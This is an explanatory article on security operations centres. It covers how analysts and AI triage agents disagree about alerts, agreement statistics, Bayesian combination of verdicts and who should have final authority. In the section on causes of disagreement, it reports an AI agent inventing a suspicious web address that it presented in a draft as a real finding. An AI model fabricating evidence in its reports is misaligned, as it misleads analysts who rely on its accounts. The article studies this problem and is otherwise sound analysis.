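# When a security analyst and an AI model disagree about an alert: whose verdict to act on, and whether to retrain on it

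## Security alerts, verdicts and the two kinds of disagreement

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack and handles the alerts its detection tools raise. Some organisations staff their own, while others pay an outside provider that serves many customers. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, put the typical team size at two to ten people. Most SOCs operate around the clock.

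Detection tools compare network traffic, logins and running programs with rules that describe suspicious patterns, and each match produces an alert. Rule writers tend to prefer broad rules because narrow ones miss attacks, but broad rules also match a lot of ordinary work. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the number of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an Illinois research facility with a security team of nine. The center's network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day between December 2020 and July 2022. An automatic blocking system handled 45% of them, leaving nearly 14,000 a day.

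### From alert to disposition

An alert is a short record, which at the Illinois centre held a time, the network addresses involved, a category and other metadata. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a redacted example from a university SOC. A machine inside the network had connected to an outside address whose name fitted the default pattern of a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. The alert contains the two addresses, the time, the sensor, a warning that attackers have used such tunnels to control infected machines, and a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate. It does not identify the machine's owner or the tunnel's purpose. To find these, an analyst has to search the SIEM (security information and event management system, the central store of logs), match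 the internal address to a device, and then match the device to a person.

Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it or escalate it. Junior (tier 1) analysts usually make this decision. Escalated alerts go to more experienced colleagues for a deeper investigation. If they confirm an attack, the SOC contains it, removes the attacker and then restores the affected systems (Habibzadeh, Feizi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025, *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*). Yang and colleagues found that the investigation took 53 days on average for the 28 attacks since 2016 with usable dates.

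Closing an alert takes far less. The analyst writes a brief report and records a disposition, the outcome under which the alert is archived. Microsoft made a closing reason mandatory in Sentinel, its SIEM product, so that customers could measure the quality of their alerts and tune out the bad ones. It also uses the classifications analysts enter in its Defender security tools as feedback on how well its detections work. An entry an analyst made to clear a queue may therefore later serve as a training label, the answer a model learns to give for that example.

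### Models that give verdicts

A verdict is an analyst's or a model's classification of an alert as malicious, benign or uncertain. The older type of model is a trained classifier. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes an alert's features as a list of numbers and returns either pass or suppress. Its developers fit the function to past alerts with known outcomes. Published results for such systems can be very good. Roelofs and co-authors (2024) tested one that combines many weak alert signals in a company of more than 50,000 employees, and report that it detected all 592 attacks with two false positives.

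Unlike a classifier, which works only with the features it receives, a language-model agent can look up more information. The agent that Banstola and colleagues built reads the ticket, checks the reputation of outside addresses, searches the SIEM, and traces the device and its owner, using each result to choose the next query. It then drafts a report with an assessment and a recommendation in the format that the SOC's analysts already use. All its tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes time but changes nothing on the network.

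On 15 alerts of the Cloudflare type, the agent's verdict was "uncertain" and the analysts closed the case as benign. They knew that students at a university set up tunnels all the time. None of the agent's tools could provide that fact, so more searching would not have helped. A verdict can also depend on how cautious the system is designed to be. *CORTEX*, a 2025 system that divides triage among several cooperating agents, declares an alert actionable if any one of its lines of investigation recommends escalation. A positive verdict therefore means that at least one line found something suspicious, which is a weaker claim than that the evidence as a whole points to an attack.

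### Why "false positive" is ambiguous

Whether a verdict was right depends on what the SOC counts as right, and the usual term, "false positive", doesn't make this clear. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. One lead analyst told them that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. Closer questioning showed that the interviewees used the term for two different things. One is a false alarm, where the tool reports a security event that did not happen. The other is an alert where the rule works as intended and the activity is real, but it is harmless or the organisation has accepted it. For instance, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java fires correctly and often in a company that has to keep old Java software running.

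Alerts of the latter type are benign true positives, which Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers. Sentinel's closing reasons include "benign positive", and Microsoft's help site gives the example of a penetration test, an attack that the organisation has ordered to test its defences. A false alarm is a reason to repair the rule, but changing the rule behind a benign true positive could make the SOC miss the same activity when an attacker carries it out.

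The border between a benign true positive and a false alarm is not sharp, though. A manager at one of the SOCs described a customer that sells a "drop table", presumably a piece of folding furniture. Each sale sets off an alert for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data. One could call the alert a benign true positive because the rule matched the exact words in its pattern, or equally a false alarm because there was no database command. Moosmann and colleagues note that there is no universally recognised definition of a false alarm.

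Yang and colleagues tried to quantify these categories. They sorted 14.4 million alerts by cause, with help from two of the centre's analysts.

| Category | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker got in or caused damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | The rule fired correctly and the activity had a legitimate explanation | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
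| Unknown | The researchers could not determine the cause | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The figures come from one SOC with an unusually open network, and they cover only network alerts. The benign share is a lower bound, since the team counted only cases with clear evidence, but it includes about 2.5 million notices of logging failures, which are unrelated to attacks and which a stricter definition would exclude. False alarms have no separate row and fall within the unknown quarter, which may also include attacks that the SOC missed.

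Attack attempts are also hard to label, because they are hostile but usually call for no response. In the university study, four alerts concerned incoming traffic that matched a malware signature and that the firewall had already dropped. The agent judged them malicious, while the analysts, who had the same facts, closed them as benign because nothing had got through. Neither side was clearly mistaken, so a SOC that wants to compare verdicts first has to decide whether "malicious" refers to the intent behind the activity, its success, or the need for someone to act. The choice also affects training. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained on failed attempts and benign triggers labelled "malicious" may produce even more irrelevant alerts, while labelling them "benign" would put patterns typical of attacks into the harmless class.

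### The two directions of disagreement

Suppose the SOC has settled its definitions, and each alert is in fact either harmless or an attack that needs a response. The SOC can then make two kinds of error. It can close an attack as benign (a false closure) or pass on a harmless alert as malicious (a false escalation).

When the model's verdict is malicious and the analyst's is benign, a SOC risks a false escalation if it follows the model and a false closure if it follows the analyst. All seven outright conflicts among the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues examined were of this type. When the verdicts are reversed, following the analyst may waste an investigation, and following the model may let an attack through. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that language-model agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack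 when their searches returned no records, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing.

In some SOCs, a classifier suppresses alerts before they reach the queue. No analyst reviews those alerts, so the SOC never records a disagreement in which the model dismissed an alert and the analyst did not. It records only those in which the model raised an alarm and the analyst dismissed it. A manager who reads those records could easily conclude that the model's only fault is excessive suspicion.

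A single false escalation usually takes some hours of an experienced analyst's time, or interrupts the business if the SOC cuts off a machine that people need. Repeated false escalations do more harm, because analysts who see too many harmless alerts stop taking alerts seriously. A false closure may do no harm if the attack fails, or it may do a great deal. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, in which attackers installed malware to steal customers' card data. A new detection tool had detected the malware, and a SOC in Bangalore had escalated the alert to its counterpart in Minneapolis, which ignored it.

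An analyst's verdict may reflect pressure at work as well as the evidence. An engineer at an outside provider told the same researchers that most analysts there were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer, and so reported a lot of them. Other SOCs judge their staff by the number of tickets they close, which creates the opposite pressure.

A SOC is also more likely to notice a false escalation than a false closure. An escalated alert goes to a second person, who investigates and usually finds that the activity was harmless. A closed alert, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, may get no further review. The "benign" disposition stays in the archive whether or not it was correct, so a SOC that counts its known mistakes will find many false escalations and few false closures even if it makes plenty of both.

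Archived alerts can contain early signs of an attack, as a case at the Illinois centre shows. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server through an account without a password. Yang and colleagues later searched a full year of connection logs for the attacker's address and found that it had scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines, including that server, on five separate days about a month before the break-in. Each scan had raised an alert, but none had stood out enough for anyone to notice. The researchers found the connection between those alerts and the break-in only because they went looking for it.

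### A running example

All the calculations from here on use an invented SOC that receives 20,000 alerts, of which 200 are attacks and 19,800 are harmless. An analyst and a model must each label every alert as an attack or harmless, without seeing the other's verdict. The analyst catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless alerts. The model catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts. Their errors are independent among the attacks and among the harmless alerts, so the model is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the analyst caught it.

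Because the analyst's and the model's errors are independent, their rates can be multiplied. The analyst misses 20% of the 200 attacks and the model catches 90% of those, so the model alone flags 200 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 36 attacks. The analyst clears 90% of the 19,800 harmless alerts and the model wrongly flags 5% of those, so the model alone flags 19,800 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 891 harmless alerts. The other rows are calculated the same way.

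| Verdicts | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both malicious | 144 | 99 | 243 |
| Model alone malicious | 36 | 891 | 927 |
| Analyst alone malicious | 16 | 1,881 | 1,897 |
| Both benign | 4 | 16,929 | 16,933 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The two disagree on 2,824 alerts, or about 14%. Those disputed alerts contain 52 of the 200 attacks, so a SOC can't safely close them all unread, but the other 2,772 are harmless. The imbalance comes from the low base rate, the share of alerts that are attacks. Even the model, which correctly clears about 95% of the harmless alerts, flags 990 of them along with 180 attacks. Ndichu and colleagues connect this problem to Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is.

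A base rate of 1% is plausible for some SOCs but far too low or far too high for others. One respondent to the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 in 200. In the Illinois data, successful attacks accounted for about one alert in 13,000. At that rate, 20,000 alerts would include one or two from successful attacks.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Analysts and agents often read the same logs, so evidence missing from those logs will mislead both. Even with the same catch rates, the 20 attacks the model missed could all be among the 40 the analyst missed. The "both benign" row would then hold 20 attacks instead of 4, and no disagreement would draw attention to any of them.

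## How often analysts and models disagree, and who turns out to be right

Banstola and colleagues recorded how often analysts at their university SOC departed from the agent's verdict. Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts ran 108 tickets through the agent. For each ticket the analyst read the agent's draft report and then filed a closing report. The researchers then sorted the verdict in each document into benign, uncertain or malicious. The counts they give imply this table:

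| Agent's draft | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

The analyst and the model gave the same verdict on 72 of 108 tickets (67%). On 29 of the 36 tickets where they differed, only one side was uncertain, and the other seven were outright conflicts. The analyst chose the milder verdict in 34 of the 36 mismatches.

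The agreement rate depends heavily on how uncertain verdicts are counted. Excluding every ticket on which either the analyst or the model was uncertain gives 60 matches in 67, or 90%. Counting only outright conflicts as disagreements gives 94%. Both percentages come from the same tickets, so a published agreement rate means little unless it is clear how uncertain verdicts were counted.

### What the university's analysts disagreed about

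Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain drafts as benign. Fifteen of those were the Cloudflare tunnel alerts, which the analysts recognised as ordinary student activity. Banstola and colleagues say the agent lacked a prior, meaning an expectation, formed before looking at the case, of how common something is. This is a fair description, but a prior only shows that most such tunnels are harmless. If an attacker had set up one of the 15, an analyst reasoning this way would have closed that ticket too.

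The researchers consider only one of the seven outright conflicts a clear error by the agent. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless public service that returns a computer's own internet address. A detection rule matches such requests because some password-stealing malware uses these services to find out where its victim is. The alert linked to a page about one such program as background, which the agent mistook for evidence. In its draft, the agent named the malware and wrote that the traffic matched the malware's behaviour, although it also noted that a search had found no matching process on the machine.

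They call the other six conflicts judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give a sender's clean reputation against a malicious signature. Four of these were the alerts about incoming traffic that the firewall had already dropped. That traffic came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud addresses that no reputation service had flagged. A clean reputation is weak evidence that traffic is harmless when anyone can rent the address by the hour, so the agent had some reason to call it malicious.

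When analysts disagreed with the agent, they usually kept its evidence but rejected its judgement. They reused at least part of the draft's text on 98 tickets, but on 34 of these they deleted the recommended action and filed the report with no action. Those 34 included 24 of the 40 drafts with an uncertain verdict and 10 of the 30 with a malicious verdict. The median score for how much of a draft's wording reached the final report was 97.4% when the verdicts matched, 96.4% when one side was uncertain, and 67.9% when the verdicts conflicted outright. A report written from scratch would still score about 50% because it covers the same incident.

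These figures can't show who was right. The analysts read the agent's draft before deciding, and they might have agreed with it less often if they hadn't seen it. They also chose which tickets to give the agent and may have avoided unusual ones. The SOC's managers allowed only experienced analysts to use the agent, and three people handled 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers also changed the agent during the study.

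No one independent of the SOC investigated the tickets again, either. This makes the 38 benign drafts, all of which analysts accepted, the most worrying part of the table. The agent may have been right each time, but if it had missed an attack and the analyst had trusted it, the ticket would still appear in the table as a match.

### How reliable each side is alone

To find out who is right, researchers need alerts whose true cause they already know. In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. They took six cases from the SOC's own alerts, old enough that nobody would remember them, and checked the cause of each against incident records and the register of the organisation's machines. Two of the six were attacks. The analysts had to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm and write down why. They had 30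 minutes, their usual tools and no AI help.

The analysts decided correctly 60 times out of 72, or 83%. On the two attacks, they decided correctly 19 times out of 24. In the other five cases, analysts dismissed the attack as a false alarm four times and gave no answer once.

Their explanations were much weaker. Of the 57 that accompanied a correct decision, only 22 (39%) identified the actual cause. In one case, a firewall rule written for the company's developers had let their traffic through and triggered the alerts. Eleven analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one could say why it was false. Some said the activity had simply felt normal. Neither years of experience nor self-confidence predicted good explanations. An analyst may therefore be right but unable to defend the verdict against a language model, which can always produce a fluent argument for its own.

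*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents SIABENCH, a set of security tasks that includes 135 alerts for triage. The researchers produced the alerts by running two common detection tools over recorded network traffic already labelled as harmless or hostile. A model received one alert and a recording of the surrounding traffic, which it could examine with command-line tools, and had to classify the alert as a true or false positive.

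The alerts came from two sets of traffic. On the larger set, with 50 attacks and 50 false positives, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 98% of the time, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%, DeepSeek-Reasoner 89% and the small GPT-4o-mini 75%. On the smaller set, with five attacks and 30 false positives, GPT-5 scored 97.1%, Claude 88.6%, DeepSeek 85.7% and GPT-4o-mini 51.4%. Each model caught four of the five attacks, so almost all the difference in their scores came from how often they flagged harmless traffic.

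An accuracy figure can mean little. In the smaller set, a program that answered "false positive" every time would miss every attack but still get 30 of the 35 alerts right, or 85.7%, the same score as DeepSeek-Reasoner.

GPT-5 wrongly flagged none of the 80 false positives in the two sets, but 80 alerts are too few to show that its error rate is close to zero. If a model wrongly flags a share *r* of harmless alerts, the chance that it makes no such mistake in 80 independent tries is (1 − *r*)⁸⁰, which is still 5% when *r* is about 3.7%. At that rate, the 19,800 harmless alerts in the running example would produce more than 700 false escalations.

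ALERT-BENCH, a test by Tsegai and colleagues, is harder than SIABENCH. The model starts with only the alert and has to decide what to search for in a working SIEM, whereas SIABENCH supplies the relevant recording. Of the 1,247 alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 225 belong to an attack. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in five set-ups, from a single pass with a few searches to designs in which the model reviews its own answer. The best set-up missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1% with the same model. AIDA divides the work among several agents and requires stronger evidence before it dismisses an alert.

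The next table compares these results with the score for always answering "benign". The ALERT-BENCH accuracies are calculated from the error rates Tsegai and colleagues report.

| Test | Attacks in the test | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "benign" | Attacks not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 analysts, European SOC | 24 of 72 decisions | 83.3% | 66.7% | 5 |
| GPT-5, SIABENCH, larger set | 50 of 100 alerts | 98.0% | 50.0% | 2 |
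| GPT-5, SIABENCH, smaller set | 5 of 35 alerts | 97.1% | 85.7% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1, best of five set-ups, ALERT-BENCH | 225 of 1,247 alerts | 92.6% | 82.0% | 91 |
| GPT-4.1 with AIDA, ALERT-BENCH | 225 of 1,247 alerts | 98.5% | 82.0% | 7 |

The table doesn't show that the models are better than the analysts, because they judged different alerts and the SIABENCH models were given the relevant traffic. Attacks were also far more common in every test than in a normal queue. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. The comparison between the last two rows is safer, because the model and the alerts are the same. The difference between 91 missed attack alerts and seven came from how the developers organised the investigation. A SOC therefore has to measure the complete system it uses, since it can't predict much about the reliability of the verdicts from the underlying model alone.

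The five ALERT-BENCH set-ups also differed often in their verdicts, even though they shared the same model and tools. All five missed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one caught each of the other 199. Many of a model's misses therefore depend on how a particular investigation went, so a second investigation, by a person or another system, has a real chance of catching them.

### Why agreement rates mislead

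Vendors often don't know the correct verdicts for a customer's alerts, so they report how often their model agrees with the customer's analysts. This measure can rank a useless program above a good model. In the running example, the analyst and the model both call 243 alerts malicious and 16,933 benign, so they agree on 17,176 of the 20,000 alerts, or 85.9%. The analyst calls 17,860 alerts benign, so a program that labels every alert benign would agree with the analyst on 89.3%, even though it would catch no attacks and the model catches 90% of them.

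Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement. The other quantity, pₑ, is the share one would expect if each side kept its own proportions of malicious and benign verdicts but handed them out without regard to the other's. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

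In the running example, the analyst labels 2,140 alerts malicious (10.7%) and the model labels 1,170 (5.85%). By chance, both would label 0.6% of alerts malicious (0.107 × 0.0585) and 84.1% benign (0.893 × 0.9415), so expected agreement, pₑ, is 84.7%. Observed agreement is 85.9%, so kappa is (0.859 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847), or about 0.08. For the program that labels every alert benign, observed and expected agreement are both 89.3%, so kappa is exactly 0.

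The same correction is useful for the university tickets. Analysts closed 71 of the 108 as benign, so an agent that always drafted "benign" would have matched them on 71 tickets, one fewer than the real agent. The real agent's kappa works out at about 0.50, compared with 0 for a constant answer, so its verdicts followed the analysts' far more closely. Part of that agreement may come from the analysts having seen the agent's draft.

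Kappa's weakness is that it depends on how common attacks are. Suppose half the alerts in the running example were attacks, while the analyst and the model kept the same error rates. Their raw agreement would fall from 86% to 80%, but kappa would rise from 0.08 to 0.60. A kappa of 0.08 therefore doesn't prove that the model is bad, and two SOCs with different alert queues can't use kappa to compare their models.

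Neither measure detects mistakes that the analyst and the model both make. If the 20 attacks the model missed were all among the 40 the analyst missed, a possibility raised in the previous section, the two would disagree on 32 fewer alerts. Raw agreement would rise from 85.9% to 86.0% and kappa from 0.077 to 0.087, even though 16 more attacks would get past both the analyst and the model.

Stellar Cyber, a company that sells software to SOCs, reports that its automated triage agrees with human analysts 99.7% of the time. This figure can't be interpreted without knowing how many alerts each side called malicious and how many benign. If the software and the analysts each called 10% of the alerts malicious, 99.7% agreement would give a kappa of 0.98, which is excellent. If each called only 0.2% malicious, kappa would be about 0.25. And if the company counted only alerts that its software had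 closed as benign, kappa would be 0 whatever the agreement rate, because the software's verdict would be the same for every alert.

For comparison, two of the university researchers independently coded 78 tickets and agreed on 99.23% of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions, for which Banstola and colleagues report a kappa of 0.965. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement. Stellar Cyber's percentage is slightly higher, but it comes without the information needed to interpret it.

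The company's counts are also inconsistent. It gives 8,047 closures as 64% of 138,475 alerts, but 8,047 is less than 6% of that total, and 64% would be about 88,600. If the 8,047 and the 64% are both correct, they must refer to a smaller group of about 12,600 alerts. A customer would need to know which alerts those were, and how the company chose them, before relying on the agreement rate.

### Where the disagreements come from

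Banstola and colleagues identify a specific cause for 21 of the 36 mismatched verdicts. Fifteen are the tunnel alerts, where the agent lacked local knowledge, five are the disputes over clean reputations, and one is the malware mix-up. These cases and the tests suggest four kinds of cause, though a single alert can involve more than one.

Some disagreements come from **missing context**, where one side has information about the organisation that the other lacks. On 12 of the university tickets, the agent's searches for the device, its user or the content of the traffic found nothing, and the analyst supplied the answer by hand. Analysts can lack context too. Those in the European exercise often complained of missing information, but Moosmann and colleagues found that nearly all of it was in the logs or the machine register, and the analysts had not found it in the time they had. These disagreements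 are relatively easy to resolve, since the side that has the information can show it to the other.

An analyst and a model can agree on the evidence and on what "malicious" means, but still require different amounts of proof. This partly explains the disputes over clean reputations. Developers can also set how much proof a model requires through its instructions. AIDA was instructed to treat a missed attack as much worse than an unnecessary escalation, and not to close an alert just because supporting records were missing. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, while the five simpler set-ups sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. Most of the extra alerts were real attacks in that test, where 18% of all alerts were attack-related. A busy analyst who expects one attack in a thousand alerts would probably demand more evidence before escalating, and would often disagree with AIDA even when neither had misread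 anything.

**Different meanings of the label.** This cause of disagreement affects the tests' answer keys as well as the verdicts. In the European exercise, the network's defences had blocked one machine's connection to an attacker's server, and security software had quarantined a malicious script on another. The researchers counted both attacks as true alarms, although both had been stopped. One of the weaker participants wrote that a case was fine because the action had been prevented. The university analysts used much the same reasoning when they closed the dropped traffic as benign. The cases differ, however, because a machine inside the network that tries to reach an attacker's server may already be infected, while a blocked attempt from outside may have affected nothing.

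In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker searching a web server for hidden directories or scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses. Some SOCs would close such alerts as routine unless the activity led to a break-in. A model that dismissed them would be scored as wrong, even though those SOCs might agree with the dismissal.

Even researchers who set the correct answers themselves can find it hard to apply one definition of a true alarm throughout a study. In a fourth European case, more than 31,000 log entries recorded a standard Windows check for an internet connection. Moosmann and colleagues list the case as a trivial false alarm, and they marked nine of the 12 analysts correct for saying so. But in a footnote they call it a true alarm, because the machine should never have run the check. The traffic was harmless but the machine was misconfigured, so the answer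 depends on whether a misconfiguration counts as a true alarm. If it does, the analysts' overall score falls from 83% to 75%.

Some disagreements are plain errors, in which one side has misread or invented the evidence. The agent that mistook background reading for a detection is one example. On another ticket, the same agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address had the four-word pattern typical of Cloudflare tunnels, which the alert had described, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst asked where the address had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it.

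People also make clear errors, and the local knowledge that helped the university analysts can cause them. In March 2023 attackers planted malicious code in the desktop application of 3CX, a maker of business telephone software, and customers received the infected program from 3CX itself. Security products detected it correctly, but some people who saw the detections initially took them for false positives. A mistake by the security product seemed much more likely than malicious code in a familiar program from a trusted supplier.

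Security products do sometimes make that mistake. In April 2010, a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to identify svchost.exe, a core Windows component, as a virus, and many Windows XP computers began to restart repeatedly. Anyone who insisted that the file was legitimate was right. An analyst who saw only a warning about a well-known program would have had to examine the file and its network activity to tell the McAfee case from the 3CX one.

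## Choosing which verdict to act on

A SOC often has to close or escalate a disputed alert before anyone has established its cause. It can still use the two verdicts to estimate the probability of an attack if it knows how often the analyst and the model are wrong. Whether that probability justifies escalating depends on how bad it would be to miss an attack compared with escalating a false alarm.

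### The chance of an attack

The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that an alert is an attack divided by the probability that it is harmless. Before anyone gives a verdict, the odds come from the base rate, and in the running example they are 200 to 19,800, or 1 to 99.

Each verdict multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of attacks that receive the verdict divided by the share of harmless alerts that receive it.

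| Verdict | Share of attacks | Share of harmless alerts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: malicious | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Analyst: benign | 20% | 90% | 0.222 |
| Model: malicious | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Model: benign | 10% | 95% | 0.105 |

By Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = prior odds × analyst's likelihood ratio × model's likelihood ratio

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the analyst's and the model's errors are independent, and they may not be if the analyst has already read the model's verdict.

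When only the model labels an alert malicious, the odds of an attack are 1/99 × 18 × 0.222, or about 4 to 99. This is a probability of 3.9%, which matches the 36 attacks among 927 alerts in the earlier table. When only the analyst labels an alert malicious, the odds are 1/99 × 8 × 0.105, a probability of 0.84% (16 attacks among 1,897 alerts). An alert flagged only by the model is more than four times as likely to be an attack as one flagged only by the analyst, because the model misses fewer attacks and raises fewer false alarms.

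*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan et al., 2021) applies the same reasoning to models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. The method describes the human by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each label to cases of each true class. It also calibrates the model, which means adjusting its probabilities until, for example, 30% of the cases it rates at 30% turn out positive. A calibrated probability already includes the base rate, so the SOC can convert it to odds and multiply by the analyst's likelihood ratio. If the model gives a 30% chance of attack and the analyst says "benign", the chance falls to 8.7%. If the model gives 90%, the same verdict lowers it to 67%.

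*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that a single confusion matrix can describe the human only because of the independence assumption. In a SOC, this assumption implies that analysts miss subtle attacks as often as obvious ones. Separate error rates for each type of alert would be more realistic, but a SOC needs many confirmed attacks to estimate them.

### When escalation pays

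Let *p* be the probability of an attack, C_FC the cost of a false closure and C_FE the cost of a false escalation. Closing the alert costs *p* × C_FC on average, and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FE. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C_FE / (C_FE + C_FC)

If a false closure and a false escalation are equally harmful, the SOC should escalate an alert when the probability that it is malicious is above 50%. If a false closure is ten times as harmful, the threshold drops to 9.1%, and if it is a hundred times as harmful, to about 1%.

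Among the alerts that only the model calls malicious, there are 891 harmless alerts and 36 attacks, so escalating them saves money when a false closure costs more than 891/36, or 24.75, times as much as a false escalation. Among those that only the analyst calls malicious, there are 1,881 harmless alerts and 16 attacks, which raises the threshold to about 118 times. If a false escalation costs $200 of staff time, the SOC should escalate the first group when a false closure costs more than $4,950 on average, and the second when it costs more than about $23,500.

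The average has to include attacks that fail and attacks that another alert reveals. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested triage in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published infrastructure. In one set-up, a language model closed 109 alerts that showed parts of an attack, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that stayed open. A SOC that counted each of those closures as a full breach would have greatly overestimated their cost.

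The break-even figures also depend on the base rate. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack, they would rise from 24.75 and 118 to about 250 and 1,190. At the Illinois centre's rate of one successful attack in about 13,000 alerts, escalating an alert that only the model flags would be justified only if a false closure cost about 3,250 times as much as a false escalation. A rule that works for one type of alert may therefore be wasteful for another in the same SOC.

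When the analyst and the model disagree, the "benign" verdict is nearly always right. In the running example, the analyst is right to dismiss 96% of the alerts that only the model flags, and the model is right to dismiss 99% of those that only the analyst flags. If the SOC always acted on the "benign" verdict for this reason, it would be right about 2,772 of the 2,824 disputed alerts, but it would dismiss the other 52, which are attacks and make up more than a quarter of all attacks in the queue.

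### Four rules for the whole queue

Most SOCs won't calculate a probability for every alert, but they can adopt a standing rule. The last three columns of this table show the total harm from each rule, measured in false escalations, when a false closure is 10, 50 or 200 times as harmful as a false escalation.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False escalations | Cost at 10 | Cost at 50 | Cost at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
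| Analyst decides | 40 | 1,980 | 2,380 | 3,980 | 9,980 |
| Model decides | 20 | 990 | 1,190 | 1,990 | 4,990 |
| Either can escalate | 4 | 2,871 | 2,911 | 3,071 | 3,671 |
| Both must agree to escalate | 56 | 99 | 659 | 2,899 | 11,299 |

Requiring the analyst and the model to agree before escalating an alert has the lowest cost up to a cost ratio of 24.75. Between 24.75 and about 118, the model should decide. Above that, either one should be able to escalate.

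Letting the analyst decide is never the best rule here, but only because the invented model has lower rates of both kinds of error than the invented analyst. The test for other error rates is to divide each side's likelihood ratio for "malicious" by its ratio for "benign", which gives 171 for the model and 36 for the analyst. However bad one kind of error is relative to the other, some other rule does at least as well as letting the side with the smaller result decide. An analyst who caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless alerts would score 361, and should have the final say whenever a false closure is between about 50 and 105 times as bad as a false escalation.

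So part of the argument over who should have authority is an empirical question that a SOC could answer from its own records. The people in that argument rarely have such records, and many work for companies with a commercial interest in the answer.

### The case for the analyst

In *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo, a vice president at the security company BlueVoyant, argues that AI should help analysts while people remain accountable for the decisions. He says automated systems can't resolve some problems alone, such as a firewall update that breaks the software for reading its logs, or months of missing records. Someone has to understand the context and reconstruct what happened. These are good examples because a model that searches incomplete logs may find nothing and call the alert benign.

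Ndichu and colleagues, who surveyed the research and had no product of their own to defend, also conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical work. They say analysts contribute, among other things, contextual judgement and the ability to recognise threats unlike anything in the model's training data.

Local knowledge is easy to include in the calculation. If speaking to a machine's owner reduces the share of attacks the analyst wrongly clears from 20% to 2%, and the analyst still clears 90% of harmless alerts, the likelihood ratio of "benign" falls from 0.222 to 0.022. The chance that an alert flagged only by the model is an attack then falls from 3.9% to 0.4%. Escalating it would be worthwhile only if a false closure did almost 250 times as much harm as a false escalation. The university analysts who recognised student tunnels also had local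 knowledge, but they relied on what was usual at the university, which is weaker evidence than a conversation with the owner.

The other argument is accountability. Leehealey, a vice president at the software company Strike48, quotes Keven Knight, chief executive of Talion Cyber Security, as saying that accountability for security decisions "cannot be transferred". If a closed alert turns out to be the start of a breach, a customer will want to know who closed it and why. A model can record its reasoning, but nobody can discipline it or hold it liable, whereas an analyst can answer for the decision and change how he or she works.

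Many organisations seem to agree that people should approve what AI does. In *Cybersecurity Operations*, a survey by the security software vendor Darktrace, 61% of security architects said AI in their SOC could act with human approval, and 9% said it could act independently. Threat analysts gave almost the same answers.

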